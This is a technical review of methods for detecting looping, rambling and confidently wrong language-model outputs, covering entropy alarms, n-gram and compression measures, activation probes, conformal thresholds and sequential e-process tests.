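$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr\big(|\ell_n - h_n| > \varepsilon\big) = 0$$

The result holds even when tokens depend on each other, but the proof assumes that every token with a nonzero probability has at least some minimum probability, such as one in ten billion. The Azuma band needs a limit on log-probabilities for the same reason.

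The difference $\ell_n - h_n$ equals $-M_n/n$, where $M_n$ is the running sum, so a typicality test is the same monitor on a different scale. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest using typicality to detect text written by a language model, which makes sense because text from another source need not be typical. But a sampled loop does come from the model, and nearly all long samples pass the test, so it cannot separate good samples from bad ones.

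Confident repetition is also hard to detect with a tighter measure than Azuma's band, which is wide because it allows for the worst case. Mudireddy and colleagues give such a measure, based on the actual spread of surprisal at each position. For 1,000 unbroken repeats at probability 0.999, the average surprisal is 0.007 below the average entropy. That gap is one standard deviation, which is not unusual. An unbroken run would need about 4,000 tokens to reach two standard deviations, and a sampled loop with these probabilities lasts that long only 2% of the time.

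Decoding methods based on similar quantities have the same weakness. Typical sampling favours tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy. In the loop, it favours the repeated token, whose surprisal is 0.007 from the entropy, compared with 6.9 for the alternative. Mirostat adjusts truncation to keep surprisal near a target. It can loosen the truncation when the text becomes too predictable, but even with no truncation, the alternative has only a one in a thousand chance of being sampled. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which proposes a sampler against verbatim loops, argues that such methods change the entropy profile without targeting the word-for-word continuation of earlier text.

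Comparing surprisal with a fixed reference, such as the average entropy of healthy outputs, would expose the loop. That comparison is a low-uncertainty alarm.

### Averages over the whole output

An average over the whole output dilutes any uncertainty that precedes a loop. Suppose an output has 500 tokens with an entropy of 0.8 and then loops at 0.008 until it reaches 4,000 tokens. The average over the output so far develops as follows:

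| Tokens so far | Average entropy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.800 |
| 805 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.404 |
| 2,000 | 0.206 |
| 4,000 | 0.107 |

At token 805 the output has the same average as healthy text. At the end it looks more confident than healthy text, with a perplexity of 1.11. A monitor that scores only finished outputs would rank this one among the safest.

Averaging over the whole output also delays a low-uncertainty alarm. With a threshold of 0.25, the alarm would go off after about 1,140 repeated tokens, compared with 70 if it used a 100-token window. To keep a record of the early uncertainty, a builder could store the highest window average seen so far. That value would stay at 0.8 however long the loop lasted, but uncertain passages in healthy text could also raise it.

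### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Averaging can also hide the signs of a wrong answer. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied 23 configurations, most of them a model paired with a benchmark in mathematics, science or coding. They computed entropy and four related signals over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each reasoning trace and over the whole trace. A simple classifier used the mean and maximum of each signal to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

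In 14 configurations, an early part of the trace predicted errors better than the whole trace did. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure. They say the model settles on a wrong path early, and later tokens "dilute the early signal". In the other nine, which they label persistent uncertainty, the full trace generally predicted errors best, because the model stayed unsure to the end and each further token added information.

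The evidence for two distinct processes is weaker than the overall result of 20 correct predictions in 23 configurations suggests. A configuration counts as committed only if its best early stretch beats the full trace, so the 14 successes in that group follow largely from the definition. The pooled advantage was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for most committed configurations the confidence interval included zero. The prediction held in six of the nine persistent configurations, and the other three were inconclusive. The labels apply to a whole configuration, so a monitor cannot use them to predict which kind of failure will occur in a particular output.

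In both a confident loop and a committed wrong answer, any uncertainty comes early and is followed by confidence. Later tokens are mostly noise for detecting a committed wrong answer, but they are the clearest evidence available of a loop, provided that the alarm responds to low uncertainty. A monitor meant to detect both would have to keep early and recent uncertainty separate.

### Disagreement among samples

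Methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, such as semantic entropy, catch many wrong answers. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to four models, sampled five answers for each of the 520 prompt-model pairs, and counted the majority answer as the model's answer.

| | Pairs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
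| At least one answer differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Disagreement among the five answers was a strong warning sign, but in 40 of the 101 errors all five agreed. Arana and colleagues note that their method, by design, cannot detect these errors, because five identical wrong answers have the same entropy as five identical right ones.

Thoria and colleagues expect agreement between samples to also miss committed failure, in which a model can reach the same wrong answer every time. Agreement still predicted errors better in their tests of three models on graduate-level science questions, where agreement among 15 samples scored about 0.78 and token-level signals from a single output scored about 0.42. Combining the two added between 0.026 and 0.045, but with 198 questions none of these gains was clearly different from zero.

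A model's samples can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a base model and its instruction-tuned version eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled each 50 times at temperature 1. The tuned model's answers covered a narrower set of topics on every prompt. The food prompt has no correct answer, so the extra agreement only reflects the training.

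The alarm most clearly misses loops under greedy decoding, which produces the same output each time, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. If one output loops, they all do, and disagreement is zero. With sampling, some outputs may loop while others don't. If each of five samples looped independently with a probability of 0.8, all five would loop about a third of the time. They would agree only if they also fell into the same loop, or into loops with the same meaning. The way loops form suggests that this happens often, but Arana and colleagues tested short answers, and no experiment described here measured disagreement among looping samples.

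Missing answers can create false agreement. A looping output usually doesn't state a final answer, so a program that extracts answers may return "none" for all five samples. If the software treats "none" as an ordinary answer, the five samples agree perfectly. The comparison also comes late, because five outputs that loop until they reach a 4,096-token cap use 20,480 tokens before it can begin.

Pesaranghader and Li conclude that token entropy and semantic entropy fail completely on confident errors. They recommend measuring expected calibration error, which groups past answers by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A group with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. A large gap like this means the model tends to be overconfident, but it does not identify which current output is failing. The measure would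 also miss a sampled loop if it were applied to single tokens, because the model gives the repeated token a probability of 0.999 and the decoder draws it 99.9% of the time, which leaves no gap between confidence and frequency.

### Low-uncertainty alarms and confident healthy text

An alarm for low uncertainty can detect a confident loop, though De Negri and colleagues found that it usually does so after the loop has begun. Healthy text can be just as confident, so the alarm may also flag normal output.

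Instruction-tuned models are especially confident when they continue their own text. G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at each token and found a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 nats on web pages. So at half the positions in an ordinary answer, the model was nearly as certain as in the worked loop, where entropy is 0.008 nats.

That comparison changes the kind of text and the chat formatting as well as the writer. In a better-controlled experiment, five instruction-tuned models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A threshold tuned on a small model may therefore cause many more false alarms on a large one. Scoring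 the text with a second model does not avoid the problem, because entropy is generally higher on another model's text, so the threshold has to be tuned again.

Long windows help distinguish healthy text from a loop because healthy text is not uniformly confident. If 90 of 100 tokens have an entropy of 0.02 and the other ten have an entropy of 1, the window averages 0.118, about 15 times the level of the loop. An alarm based on the highest entropy in the window might work even better, since a verbatim loop should contain no uncertain tokens, but this would need testing.

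Confidence can also grow in the course of a healthy output. G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue web texts at several temperatures. At temperature 1, entropy stayed roughly flat. At lower temperatures it fell as the text grew longer, and at a high temperature it rose. They then varied a single token and recorded how the entropy at the next position changed. If a token has surprisal $S$ and the entropy before it was $H$, the relative change in entropy was approximately

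$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

with a positive constant $a$. A token less surprising than expected makes the model more confident about the next one. The term $S - H$ is the martingale increment with its sign reversed. At temperature 1 it averages zero, but a lower temperature favours likely tokens, so $S$ tends to fall below $H$ and the entropy declines step by step. In chat format $\beta$ was strongly negative, which means that entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. They measured this only at the start of the answer, so it may not hold later on.

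A fixed threshold that is safe at token 200 may therefore be too high at token 3,000 at a low decoding temperature. Thresholds are also harder to set for agents, because their context mixes the model's own text with files, search results and tool output. G. and Lindsey did not test such mixtures.

Quotation lowers entropy too. A passage the model has memorised is easy to predict, and so is a passage it copies from the prompt, because the copying shortcut that Xu and colleagues found works on any earlier text. Code probably also has long stretches where the model is confident, since closing brackets, indentation and repeated variable names are easy to predict. The builder has to measure how long these stretches are for their own model and tasks.

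Ettifouri and colleagues write in their follow-up paper that low entropy can indicate either confident progress or a confident loop. A longer window or a stricter threshold reduces the overlap between the two cases but does not remove it. When a user asks for the same sentence a hundred times, the correct output can have the same entropy at every token as a loop of a hundred copies.

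## Signals to combine with confidence

A monitor can also use the generated text, the probability of the end token, the length of the output and the model's internal activations to separate confident loops from confident healthy text. These signals differ in how much compute and access to the model they need, and in which failures they miss.

### Counting repeated text

Suppose a loop and a search each produce ten lines of output. Every line of the loop reads "N = 41: no". In the search, the number rises by one per line, from 41 to 50, and the rest of the line stays the same. If N, the equals sign, the number, the colon and "no" count as one token each, both outputs have 50 tokens.

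Seq-rep-n, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the share of n-grams (runs of n tokens) that repeat an earlier one. De Negri and colleagues compute it over a sliding window. If $G_t$ is the list of n-grams inside the window at token $t$, the score is

$$s_t = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{set}(G_t)|}{|G_t|}$$

where $\mathrm{set}(G_t)$ contains each distinct n-gram once. Both outputs contain 47 4-grams. Only 5 of them are distinct in the loop, which gives 1 − 5/47 = 0.89. In the search 39 are distinct, because all but one kind of 4-gram include the changing number, and the score is 0.17.

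Rep/ℓ is the share of single tokens in the window that already occurred in the preceding ℓ tokens. With ℓ = 20, the loop scores 45/50 = 0.90. The search scores 36/50 = 0.72, since four of the five tokens in each new line have occurred before.

The repeated-n-gram rule counts how many times the n-gram ending at the current token has occurred in the whole output so far. If that count is $c_t$, the score is $1 - 1/c_t$, so a threshold of 0.95 corresponds to 20 occurrences.

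| Measure | Loop | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-rep-2 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Seq-rep-4 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Seq-rep-5 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Rep/ℓ with ℓ = 20 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Repeated 4-grams, highest score | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Repeated 5-grams, highest score | 0.90 | 0 |
| Share of tokens inside a recurring 4-gram | 1 | 0.72 |
| Compression ratio | 5.0 | 2.3 |

All the measures score the loop high, but their scores for the search differ. Any run of five tokens in the search contains a number, so no 5-gram recurs, while the 4-gram made of the colon, "no", "N" and the equals sign occurs nine times. The chosen n should therefore be longer than the fixed part of any template expected in healthy output. Even the 30-grams that Pipis and colleagues use would recur in a search with 40-token lines and one changing number per line. But a longer n misses loops in which a word changes every cycle.

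The window must also be long enough to hold several cycles. In an established loop with a cycle of 40 distinct tokens, seq-rep-4 is zero over a 32-token window, 0.59 over 100 tokens and 0.96 over 1,024. When De Negri and colleagues tuned seq-rep-n and rep/ℓ on three models, they arrived at windows of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Over a window that long, these metrics measure how repetitive the output has been so far, so they also flag outputs that follow a template from the start.

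The rep/ℓ score also depends on the look-back, ℓ. With ℓ = 4, the short loop above would score zero, because each token last occurred five places earlier. If the window is short, a look-back of the same length can make healthy text score too high. With both set to 128 tokens, so many healthy outputs reached the maximum score that the threshold flagged almost none of the looping text. With both set to 512, the rule flagged between about half and four fifths of the looping text, depending on the model.

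Decimal expansions are hard for some repetition metrics. If each digit is a token, nearly every digit in a healthy expansion also appears in the previous 50 tokens, so rep/ℓ is close to 1 with or without a loop. Seq-rep-2 over 1,000 digits is at least 0.90 because there are only 100 possible digit pairs. Seq-rep-4 works much better because random digits score about 0.05, while a short repeating block scores close to 1.

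These measures need only the visible text, so they also work on closed models. They require a few table lookups per token, which should add little compute compared with running the network.

### Compression ratio

A compression program replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the version used in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser:

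$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{number of characters in the text}}{\text{number of bytes after zlib compression}}$$

Each of the two example outputs has 110 characters, including line breaks. zlib compresses the loop to about 22 bytes and the search to about 47, which gives compression ratios of 5.0 and 2.3. Whisper treats a ratio above 2.4 as a failure, so the search would narrowly pass. If the search continued to N = 60, it would fail, although every line would still add something new.

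The ratio depends on more than repetition. A random digit carries 3.32 bits but takes 8 bits as a character, so an ideal compressor would reach a ratio of 2.41 on random digits with no loop. The formula also divides characters by bytes. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so Chinese text has a lower ratio than English text that compresses equally well, and a threshold chosen for English will miss more loops in Chinese.

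A compression ratio computed over the whole output can miss a loop that follows a long healthy passage. Suppose 8,000 characters of healthy text compress to 4,000 bytes and the next 1,000 characters are a loop that adds only 10 bytes. The ratio is then 2.24, which is below Whisper's threshold. Compressing only recent text avoids this.

### Whisper's separate checks

Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second segments. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced it, describes two checks on each transcribed segment. A segment fails if its average log-probability is below −1 or its compression ratio is above 2.4. Documentation hosted by Mintlify also lists 2.4 as the software's default compression-ratio threshold.

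The log-probability check flags outputs with high uncertainty. An average log-probability of −1 means an average surprisal of 1 nat, or a perplexity of 2.7. A confident loop has an average log-probability close to zero, so it passes this check but fails the compression check. Garbled text without repetition can pass the compression check but fail the log-probability check. Failing either check is enough to flag an output, so passing one cannot offset failing the other.

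After a failure, Whisper transcribes the segment again at a higher temperature. The temperature starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.2 to 1.0, so Whisper makes at most six attempts. Deepgram, a speech-recognition vendor, says this can make transcription up to six times slower.

Separate checks also preserve the reason for a failure. Whisper treats a segment as silent if the model assigns a high probability to no speech and the average log-probability is low. Its code once also treated segments that failed the compression check as silent, so it skipped the retries. A later change, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, limits this treatment to segments that fail the log-probability check.

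The evidence on how much the retries help is mixed. The Whisper paper reports an average word error rate of 10.6% both before and after adding them, with identical figures on all seven datasets, although its text says that each added step improved the results. Either the retries made no difference on those recordings or the table repeats a row by mistake. They did matter in a test described in the GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback*, where repeated text replaced more than half of a broadcast with the retries switched off.

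### One score for repetition and uncertainty

Ettifouri and colleagues instead add the two kinds of evidence together. At each token they compute

$$a_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,r_t + 0.3\,u_t)$$

Here $r_t$ measures how much of the text in a sliding window is covered by recurring n-grams, and $u_t$ measures how far entropy spikes above its recent level. The paper describes both terms in words, without formulas. The score needs the generated text and the whole next-token distribution, but no training.

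| Situation | $r$ | $u$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident loop | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Entropy spike without repetition | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Repetition with an entropy spike | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The search above, using 4-grams | 0.72 | 0 | 0.50 |

In a confident loop, the whole score of 0.7 comes from repetition. If the builder removed $r_t$, the score would be zero.

The weights also limit how much uncertainty can affect the score. The score averaged 0.23 on healthy outputs from the uncompressed model, and Ettifouri and colleagues set the baseline for their alarm at 0.41. Only scores above the baseline count towards an alarm. An entropy spike adds at most 0.3, so it cannot trigger an alarm without repetition. Without a spike, $r_t$ must exceed 0.59 for the score to pass the baseline, which happens in the harmless search if $r_t$ uses 4-grams.

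Mathematical text is repetitive even when it is correct. Ettifouri and colleagues found that recurring n-grams covered more than 60% of the text in correct answers when measured over the whole output, so they evaluated their results by back-to-back repetition instead.

The combined score can also miss sustained uncertainty. Because $u_t$ compares entropy with its recent level, it should fall once entropy has stayed high for a while. An output that rambles in varied words could therefore score low on both terms. Ettifouri and colleagues have not yet compared the combined score with its two parts on real outputs, so it is unclear whether the entropy term helps.

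### Loops that change as they repeat

*Nougat* (2023) describes a model that converts images of academic pages into text. The model got stuck repeating itself on 1.5% of its test pages, and more often on unfamiliar kinds of document. Sometimes it alternated between two sentences and changed a few words each time. In reference lists, it sometimes numbered its own repetitions.

A loop that numbers its copies, such as the same reference written as item 41, item 42 and so on, has the same structure as the legitimate search, so every text measure above gives the two the same or nearly the same score. Only the meaning differs, because each line of the search rules out a new number. De Negri and colleagues prompted their labelling model to check whether deleting every occurrence but the first would lose information needed for the task. Even so, human reviewers overturned 17 of its 1,017 loop labels,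 and most of those 17 outputs were searches or enumerations that were still producing useful content.

The authors of the page reader looked for loops in the logits instead. At each token $i$ they record the largest logit, $\ell_i$. They compute its variance over a sliding window of 15 tokens, which gives a new series $V_i$, and then compute the variance of that series from position $x$ to the end of the output:

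$$E(x) = \mathrm{Var}(V_x, V_{x+1}, \dots, V_{\text{end}})$$

An output counts as repetitive if $E$ drops below 6.75 and stays there. During generation, the end of the output is unknown, so the test uses the last 200 tokens and half the threshold.

The rule tests whether the size of the largest logit's fluctuations stays unusually steady. Suppose the windowed variance in healthy text spends half its time at 2 and half at 10. The variance of those values is 16, well above the threshold. If a loop keeps the windowed variance between 0.5 and 1.5, the variance of the values is at most 0.25. A loop can stay this steady even when a few words change and exact matching fails. But a long cycle that alternates between easy and difficult tokens could keep $E$ high.

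The calculation takes little compute, but it requires raw logits, which closed models rarely provide. The threshold is also specific to each model. Adding the same number to every logit at one step changes the largest logit but not the probabilities, so two models with identical probabilities can have different values of $E$.

*Nougat* gives no false-alarm or detection rate for the rule. *LOCR* (2024) uses the same check to measure how often its own, later page reader fails, and reports rates of 1.3% on quantum physics pages and 1.8% on marketing pages. These rates exclude any loops the check missed.

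### The probability of the end token

A runaway output continues because the decoder never draws the end token. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes this for loops in document readers. A monitor that tracks the end token's probability could in principle detect all four kinds of runaway output, whether or not the text repeats.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, track the gap between the largest logit and the logit of the end token, averaged over the output so far:

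$$d_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(\max_v z_{t,v} - z_{t,\text{end}}\Big)$$

At temperature 1, a gap of $d$ at one step means the end token is $e^{-d}$ times as probable as the most probable token. With a gap of 10, it is about 22,000 times less probable.

They use this average to help force an overlong output to stop, but it would probably make a poor alarm because the end token is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence, even in healthy text. Suppose the gap is 15 at 19 of every 20 tokens and 2 at the twentieth, where the sentence ends. The average is 14.35. If the model then becomes less likely to stop and the gap at sentence ends rises to 12, the average rises only to 14.85, even though the end token at those points has gone from 14% as probable as the top token to less than 0.001% as probable.

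A better signal would be the highest end-token probability in a recent window, or the end-token probability at sentence ends only. This could distinguish an output that has continued by chance from one that is unlikely to stop. If the end token had a probability of 0.2 at each of the last ten sentence ends, 11% of outputs would still be running, and those would probably stop within the next few sentences. If the probability has stayed near zero for 2,000 tokens, the output will probably continue for a long time.

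Using low end-token probability as an alarm would cause false alarms on healthy long outputs, since the probability is also low when a model is halfway through a long proof or program. The monitor should read the distribution before truncation, because truncation can set the end token's probability to zero. An interface that lists only the few most likely tokens will usually leave out the end token, so the monitor needs access to that token specifically. None of the experiments discussed here tested end-token probability as an alarm.

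### Output length

Monitoring length requires only counting tokens, and an output that never ends will eventually exceed any limit. If healthy outputs are short, a limit well below the token cap can be useful. In Ettifouri and colleagues' experiment with the compressed model, correct answers averaged 828 tokens and incorrect ones 1,286. But a few correct answers ran to the cap, so a lower limit would have flagged some good outputs.

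De Negri and colleagues include a rule that raises an alarm only at the last token of a capped output, which finds almost every loop but saves no computation. They also note that in two of their three models, loops usually began after healthy outputs had ended. Length can therefore help identify loops before the cap, and part of a more complicated monitor's success may come from length.

Zhang and colleagues combine output length with running time and peak use of the graphics processor. They treat the three numbers as a vector, and their index is its magnitude divided by that of the average vector for harmless requests. Unless the numbers are rescaled first, the token count dominates. If a typical request runs for 10 seconds, uses 80% of the processor and produces 400 tokens, and a suspicious one runs for 100 seconds, uses 95% and produces 4,000 tokens, the index is 9.8, while the ratio of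 token counts alone is 10. The index can be computed only after a request finishes, so it can help lower a user's priority for later requests but cannot help stop the current output.

### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. De Negri and colleagues use

$$s_t = \sigma\big(w^\top \mathrm{LN}(h_t) + b\big)$$

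where $h_t$ is the vector of activations at one layer, LN rescales it, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. They train the probe to output 1 from 256 tokens before the onset and 0 earlier, so that it learns to respond before the repetition is visible.

Running a simple probe takes little additional compute because the model has already computed the activations. A stronger version also trains small additions to the network's layers. The model that writes the text must stay unchanged, so the altered layers process the text in a separate pass through part of the network. Both versions require access to the model's internals and training examples with the onset of looping marked. The training data contained 567 to 1,668 looping outputs per model.

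A probe may learn to detect something other than an approaching loop. In healthy outputs, the probes flagged more tokens as the output grew longer, which suggests that they partly respond to length. De Negri and colleagues did not test whether the probes can distinguish a loop from legitimate repetition. There is also no particular reason to expect a probe trained on loops to detect rambling.

Activations are the most promising signal for detecting circling. Duan and colleagues found that activations can fall into a cycle while the wording still changes. Their detector classifies each sentence from the last layer's activations and accumulates the results. There is weaker evidence that activations help detect unending outputs in general. De Negri and colleagues report that Renuka Oladri and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would use up its token budget, and that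 it reached an AUROC of 0.61 (0.5 is chance) on one model.

### Matching signals to failures

Text measures miss circling and varied rambling because these seldom repeat exact wording. Low-uncertainty alarms probably miss them too, since the model keeps choosing new words. Only output length is certain to catch them, and it does so late. In the table, "untested" means that no experiment discussed here measured the combination.

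| Signal | Access needed | Verbatim loop | Number loop | Circling in new words | Varied rambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-uncertainty alarm | Token probabilities | Usually | Usually | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Repeated n-grams, seq-rep-n | Text | Yes, if the window spans several cycles | Yes, if n is at least about 4 | Rarely | No |
| Rep/ℓ | Text | Yes, if the look-back spans a cycle | Poorly, as healthy digits score high | Rarely | No |
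| Compression ratio | Text | Yes | Yes, but healthy digits come close to 2.4 | Rarely | No |
| Combined score | Text and full distribution | Yes | Probably | Rarely | Unlikely |
| Variance of the largest logit | Logits | Yes, in document readers | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| End-token probability | Probability of the end token | Plausible, untested | Plausible, untested | Plausible, untested | Plausible, untested |
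| Output length | Token count | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Yes | Not tested separately | Possibly | Weak evidence |

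## Setting an alarm threshold and what it guarantees

Each of these signals gives a number at every token, and the builder has to decide how extreme that number must be to trigger the alarm. Unlike a threshold chosen by eye, one set using healthy outputs can guarantee a bound on the false-alarm rate, provided that future healthy outputs resemble the ones the builder collected.

### A threshold from healthy outputs

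Take a score that rises with suspicion, such as the 1/(1 + average entropy) of De Negri and colleagues. The builder collects $n$ healthy outputs, runs the monitor over each from start to finish, and records the highest score that each output reaches. The threshold is the value at rank

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

when these $n$ highest scores are sorted from lowest to highest. Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the builder will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call this threshold a conformal quantile.

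With 99 healthy outputs and a rate of 5%, $k$ is 0.95 × 100 = 95. A new healthy output raises an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the 95th value, which places it among the top five of all 100 outputs. If it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, this happens 5 times in 100.

The ranks are equally likely if the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the 100 outputs is as probable as any other. Independent outputs from the same model, settings and mix of prompts meet this condition. Tokens within an output may depend on each other in any way, because each output contributes a single number. This allows scores computed over sliding windows, where neighbouring values share almost all their tokens.

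If the 95th value is 0.85, the alarm goes off when the window's average entropy falls below 0.18 nats. A loop with an entropy of 0.008 scores 0.99, so it triggers the alarm.

The guarantee can fail if the builder tries many window lengths on the 99 outputs and keeps the most favourable one, because this fits the monitor to those outputs. The builder therefore needs separate data to choose the signal and window. Labelling errors can set the threshold too high. If ten of the 99 "healthy" outputs were really loops and scored higher than all the others, they would fill ranks 90 to 99. The threshold would then be a typical loop's score, so the monitor would miss about half of all loops.

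### The rate for one calibration set

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a builder has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the spread. If the outputs are independent and no two scores are equal, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with mean $\alpha$ and variance

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

With 99 calibration outputs and a target rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the true rate across calibration sets is √(0.05 × 0.95/101) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Roughly one calibration set in ten gives a true rate above 8%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean of the true rate across calibration sets.

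A builder who wants assurance about a particular threshold can take a higher rank. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the smallest rank $j$ for which

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge j\big) \le \delta$$

where Bin is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials. The true false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha$ for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. The table compares the two rules at 5%, with $\delta$ also at 5%.

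| Healthy outputs | Rank for 5% on average | Standard deviation of the true rate | Rank for at most 5% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | None |
| 59 | 57 | 2.8 points | 59 |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 98 |
| 999 | 950 | 0.7 points | 961 |

The added confidence requires a higher threshold, which misses more failures. With 99 outputs, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 98th value lowers the average false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%, but failures that score between the two values no longer trigger an alarm. With fewer than 59 outputs, even a threshold at the highest score does not give the required confidence. A 1% limit at the same confidence requires 299 outputs. Thresholds of this kind are older than language models, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) finds the same use of ranks and minimum sample sizes in earlier work on classification.

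Both rules also limit only the false-alarm rate averaged over all kinds of output. If 90% of healthy outputs are chat answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 10% are programs with a rate of 41%, the overall rate is 5%. A builder can calibrate each kind separately, but then needs at least 19 healthy outputs of each kind to keep its false-alarm rate to 5% or less on average.

### Checking after every token

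Running an ordinary statistical test repeatedly raises its false-alarm rate. Suppose a test on normally distributed data has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once. If someone runs it after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first alarm, the chance rises to about 19%. With unlimited checks, it approaches 100%.

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in science, where researchers collect data until a result becomes significant. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. A monitor may repeat its check thousands of times during one output.

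The conformal threshold avoids this problem because it is based on each output's highest score, which already accounts for every check. But it uses only that peak. A score that stays slightly above normal for 500 tokens may be more suspicious than one brief spike, and a monitor that adds up evidence across tokens can detect it. Such a monitor needs a time-uniform test, which bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm during an output.

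### Betting against a healthy output

Ettifouri and colleagues build their test on a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at every token that the alarm score $a_t$ will exceed a baseline $\mu_0$. After $n$ tokens the gambler has

$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda(a_t-\mu_0)\big)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bets. The score and the baseline also lie between 0 and 1, so every factor is positive and the gambler never goes into debt. The alarm goes off when the money reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

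The null hypothesis, the condition that defines a healthy output, is

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid \text{past}] \le \mu_0 \quad\text{at every token } t$$

Under this condition each factor has a mean of at most one given the past, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[E_n \mid \text{past}] = E_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda(\mathbb{E}[a_n \mid \text{past}]-\mu_0)\big) \le E_{n-1}$$

The gambler cannot expect to profit from any bet. An e-process is a process that is never negative and whose expected value is at most one whenever someone stops it.

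The bound on false alarms follows quickly. Let the gambler stop when the money first reaches $1/\delta$, or at token $N$ if it has not done so by then. The expected amount at that moment is at most one. Outputs that raised an alarm contribute at least $1/\delta$ each to this expectation, and the others contribute at least zero:

$$1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[E_{\text{stop}}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\delta}\,\Pr(\text{alarm by token } N)$$

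The probability of an alarm is therefore at most $\delta$. Since $N$ can be as large as we like, the bound covers outputs of any length. This is Ville's inequality:

$$\Pr\big(E_n \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } n\big) \le \delta$$

It needs neither independent tokens nor a calibration set, but the null hypothesis has to hold at every token.

### The cost of healthy text

For example, suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\mu_0 = 0.41$, the value Ettifouri and colleagues chose. Their combined score is 0.7 in a confident loop, so each token multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.41) = 1.145. From a fresh start, the money passes 20 after 23 tokens.

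A real output usually contains healthy text before the loop. If each healthy token scores 0.23, the average that Ettifouri and colleagues measured, the money is multiplied by 0.91 at each token. After 1,000 tokens, only about 10⁻⁴¹ is left. A loop that begins then needs 719 tokens to bring the money up to the threshold of 20. Under a cap of 1,500 tokens, only 500 remain, so the alarm would never go off.

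Changing the size of the bets does little to help, because smaller bets reduce the losses and the later gains by similar proportions.

| Bet size λ | Tokens to alarm from a fresh start | Tokens to alarm after 1,000 healthy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 741 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 719 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 776 |

### Resetting the sum

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. Ettifouri and colleagues use a version that works with the logarithm of the gambler's money and does not let it fall below zero:

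$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_n = \max\big(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log(1+\lambda(a_n-\mu_0))\big)$$

In the example, 1,000 healthy tokens leave the sum at zero. When a loop then begins, the sum takes 23 tokens to reach log 20 = 3.0, the same as from a fresh start.

The reset invalidates the 5% guarantee. Ville's inequality covers only one attempt at reaching 20, but each return to zero restores the gambler's lost money and starts another attempt. A long healthy output may include many attempts.

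Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, work out what remains. They start a new e-process at every token and combine them, either by taking the largest, which corresponds to CUSUM, or by adding them up. The sum is known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. An e-detector is a non-negative process $M$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ on healthy data. Both combinations meet this condition because each token adds one new gambler with one unit of money. If the alarm goes off when $M$ reaches $c$, the average number of healthy tokens before a false alarm is at least $c$.

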